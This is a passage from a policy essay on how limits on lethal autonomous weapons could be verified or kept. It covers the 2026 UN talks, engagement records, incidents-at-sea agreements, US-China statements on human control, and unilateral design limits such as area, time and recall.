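The experts will build on a text they adopted by consensus on 4 September. That same day, American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt whether there would be any agreement, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

The Washington Post later reconstructed the final session from documents and the accounts of three people familiar with it. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The table combines the Post's findings with Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*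 (2026) and what delegates said the following week.

| Clause | Result on 4 September |
|---|---|
| A definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Kept |
| Human control and judgment, as needed to obey the law of war | Kept |
| A person reviews targets that AI has identified | Removed |
| Weapons behave predictably and reliably | Removed |
| Investigators can trace and explain an attack | Removed |
| Lawyers review a weapon again after a modification | Removed |
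| A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Removed, according to Brazil |

States could easily keep the remaining requirement, human control and judgment, in a major war because it would restrict them so little. Italy's delegate described control and judgment as exercised "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the area, the time and the types of target before launch could claim to exercise them indirectly, and that claim would cover most level 2 attacks.

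In a major war, the missing clause on reliability would have outlasted the one on human review of targets. Even a losing state would want reliable weapons, because unreliable ones waste explosives and hit its own troops. It would drop human review much sooner, once jamming or a shortage of operators made review difficult.

### Why nobody can count human approval

A treaty that required human approval would also need some way to show that armies were obeying it. A drone that searches for tanks might photograph a vehicle and use software to estimate how likely it is to be a tank. If the estimate is high enough, the drone either sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval or attacks at once. Only that last instruction has to differ between the two versions of the drone, which can have the same airframe, camera, computer and explosive.

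An army could send new software to ten thousand drones overnight and restore the old version before an inspection. It could not simply promise to stop updating the drones, because in war they need updates every few weeks to handle new decoys and jamming.

Limits would still be difficult to verify under the experts' definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" would cover a drone able to attack alone even when its operators had switched that ability off, so inspectors wouldn't need to check whether it was on. But they would still have to find the ability in the software, and an update could add it later.

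Inspectors could ask to read the software, though few armies would agree, since anyone who understood it could learn to fool the drones. The inspectors would then have to confirm that the drones in the hangar ran the same version. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drones carry forbidden software and inspectors can check 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are clean is about 0.95^50, or 8%, so the inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. But their inspection would not detect forbidden software that the army installed the next morning.

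Even so, weak inspections could help two cautious states in peacetime. In the earlier example, a government that saw a rival's swarm display raised its estimate that the rival had delegated to 38%, or 20 cases in 52. That was above the one-in-three threshold at which it would delegate too. Suppose an inspection catches half of the rivals that have delegated and never wrongly flags a cautious one. Then 10 rivals that have delegated and 32 cautious ones pass, so the chance that a rival who passes has delegated is 10 in 42, or 24%. That is below the threshold, so the government can keep waiting. A month into a war, with the inspectors gone and new software arriving every week, the government could no longer rely on that inspection.

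The 1979 SALT II arms treaty used externally visible differences to distinguish between similar bombers with different roles. Drones have few useful differences of this kind. A rule that every drone must carry an antenna would ban the later versions of Russia's V2U, which had no means of communication. But it would also ban fibre-optic drones, which give a pilot more control than radio does, and it would allow a drone that carries an antenna but doesn't use it.

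States could limit the number or range of drones instead of their autonomy, which would make swarms less dangerous whether a human or an algorithm approves their attacks. But a losing state would almost certainly break such a limit, because it needs drones, autonomous or not.

**Records of engagements.** In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store a file for each attack with the images, the time and the identity of the person who approved it. A computer would generate a short code from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. The army would send only the original code to a neutral body, which could request the file after a complaint and check it against the code. The army would reveal nothing about its tactics before such a request, and it couldn't alter the record after sending the code without being detected.

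This would expose a forged record but not a missing one, so an army could leave some attacks out. It could also let a program press the approval button. Even an accurate record might show an operator approving a target every few seconds without looking.

A losing state might keep such records for itself, to find out why its drones were missing their targets. It might be less willing to share them, and allies may be the only ones able to insist, since they can withhold weapons until it does. But they may not insist for long. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions, which many US allies had banned, because ordinary shells were running short.

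**Inspection after an incident.** Ukrainian investigators were able to study the software of the drones at Zaporizhzhia because Russia had left the computers unencrypted. An army that expects inspectors will encrypt its computers or set them to erase their data, and many weapons destroy the evidence when they explode. The attacked state usually holds the wreckage, so the accused state can call the evidence fake.

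Establishing whether a state had broken a limit might change little. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack, and the next month Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. A state fighting for survival would admit inspectors mainly if it expected them to clear it, or if it needed support from governments that were waiting for their findings.

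### Rules for what the other side can see

The United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous encounters at sea without inspections. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft routinely harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and to signal their intentions. It also banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

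The agreement required little trust because a captain can see whether another ship is aiming its guns. It also left both navies with all their weapons. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a "quiet success" in 1985. It had an early test in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Neither fired, though both had stronger reasons for restraint than the agreement.

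In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement could keep swarms a set distance from crewed ships and from each other, ban mock attack runs, and require an uncrewed vessel to signal when it was operating by itself. Distance alone would help a good deal. Two swarms closing at 100 metres a second take 30 seconds to cover 3 kilometres but five minutes to cover 30, which would give an officer time to at least call someone. The signal would be less useful, because a navy could send a false one.

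The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea didn't stop Soviet ships from deliberately ramming two American warships in February 1988, in Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed. Such an agreement would also lose most of its effect between two states at war, since each would be attacking the other on purpose. It could still matter between a state at war and neutral powers. A losing state has good reason to avoid a second enemy, so it might keep its swarms away from a neutral navy's ships long after it had stopped restraining them elsewhere.

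Washington and Beijing have taken a small step in this direction. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither the channel nor the memorandum is known to include rules for how machines should behave when they encounter each other.

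Although a telephone call can't interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, it could explain a malfunction before either government decides how to retaliate, provided someone answers. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States to protest against the House speaker's visit to Taiwan. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A government would be more likely to keep the line open in a war if its officers valued the calls and did not see them as a favour to the other side.

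### Promises that nobody can check

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is one sentence in the accounts the two governments published. It doesn't define its terms, provide for inspections, or cover the software used to warn leaders of an attack.

Both countries could easily keep this promise, because neither gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Either might be tempted to break it if it were losing and began to doubt that it could still retaliate. The same fear led the Soviet Union to build its Perimeter system. Having more warheads that could survive an attack would do more to preserve the promise than a longer agreement, and so would an enemy that visibly avoided attacking the country's nuclear forces.

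Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

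TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. On Bessent's wording, it rules out a machine starting a war (level 4), but it does not rule out a person launching a major operation and leaving the individual attacks to drones. A losing state could let swarms fight each other for a week and still claim to have kept its word, because a general ordered the first launch.

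The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding. States that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously, train its users, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the final version dropped an early draft's call for human control over nuclear decisions. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

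The declaration has its best chance of surviving a war if officers form the right habits beforehand. Those who have learned to test software and to distrust it a little won't forget how in wartime. A losing army would shorten the tests, but it would have a selfish reason to keep them, especially where a failure could hit its own side. It would drop senior oversight sooner, because oversight takes time and a commander at the front can't easily see its benefits.

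### What a state can do alone

A state can limit its own weapons without a rival's agreement. Some of these limits also make the weapons more useful, which gives the state a reason to keep them beyond any promise it has made.

**Area, time and targets.** Software can confine a drone to a set area, end its search after a set time and restrict it to certain kinds of vehicle. Suppose 200 civilian lorries are driving around an area of 100 square kilometres, and the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a military vehicle. A drone that scans all of them will find two false targets on average. If the army confines it to 5 square kilometres containing ten lorries, the same software will find an average of one false target in every ten flights. The area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, so an army whose enemy jams satellite navigation needs a time limit as well.

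A losing state will want to widen the area in which its autonomous weapons may attack as its front line moves and its scouts lose track of the enemy. It will also want to add lorries to the list of permitted targets, and then soldiers. But a state retreating across its own territory is fighting among its own people and close to its own troops, which is a strong reason to keep the area small. That reason doesn't apply to weapons sent far behind enemy lines, so the state would probably loosen its limits there first.

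Approving a target requires far less communication than piloting a drone, so the link can be made more resistant to jamming. Live video might need 2 megabits a second. A compressed still image of 20 kilobytes takes 16 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second, and the reply can be a single yes or no. Because the slower link carries data at one two-hundredth of the speed, engineers can spread its signal across a wide band of frequencies. If power and bandwidth stay the same, it can then tolerate roughly 200 times as much jamming.

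An army could therefore let software fly its drones and still have a person approve each target, as long as the target won't disappear within 16 seconds. Even if it were losing, it would have little reason to abandon the communications link to that person, because the link also brings back information about the enemy. But it would need to have bought enough links in advance. Better links won't help against a missile seconds away or when a thousand drones need approval at once, and a strong enough jammer close to the target can still block the signal.

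A state could let machines fire without human approval only at incoming missiles and drones. It would keep this automation however the war went, because its ships and cities would depend on it, but the restriction to defence would be harder to keep. An interceptor drone is a small aircraft with an explosive charge, and new software might let it attack a lorry as readily as a Shahed attack drone. A fixed gun with a range of a kilometre suits the restriction better, because it can't hit distant targets whatever its software allows, and the enemy can see that.

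A side that was losing would be more tempted to let defensive machines shoot back at whoever fired. A commander might resist if return fire had already killed friendly soldiers, but may have no reason to if the enemy is firing from empty hills.

Engineers can make a weapon recallable by having it continue only while it keeps receiving permission, or by having it continue until it receives an order to stop. American nuclear bombers followed the first rule during the Cold War, turning back at a set point unless a coded order told them to continue. Jamming makes that kind of weapon harmless, but it makes a weapon that waits for a stop order impossible to recall. A losing army whose enemy jams well will be drawn to the second design, because those weapons keep attacking when jammed.

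A time limit avoids the choice because it needs no signal. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. This protected both neutral shipping and the navy that had laid the mines. A small drone with a 30-minute battery already has such a limit, but designers would have to build one into drones that land beside a road and wait for days, or uncrewed submarines that patrol for months.

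A losing state also has reason to keep control over when its weapons stop, because it may soon need a ceasefire. If its drones can fly for only 30 minutes, a ceasefire that starts at noon can take full effect by 12:30. If thousands of drones are lying in wait and cannot receive orders, the enemy will keep losing soldiers after the ceasefire starts and may not believe that nobody ordered the attacks. Leaders who still hope to win, or who expect to lose their positions because of a ceasefire, may not give this much weight until it is too late to change the weapons' design.
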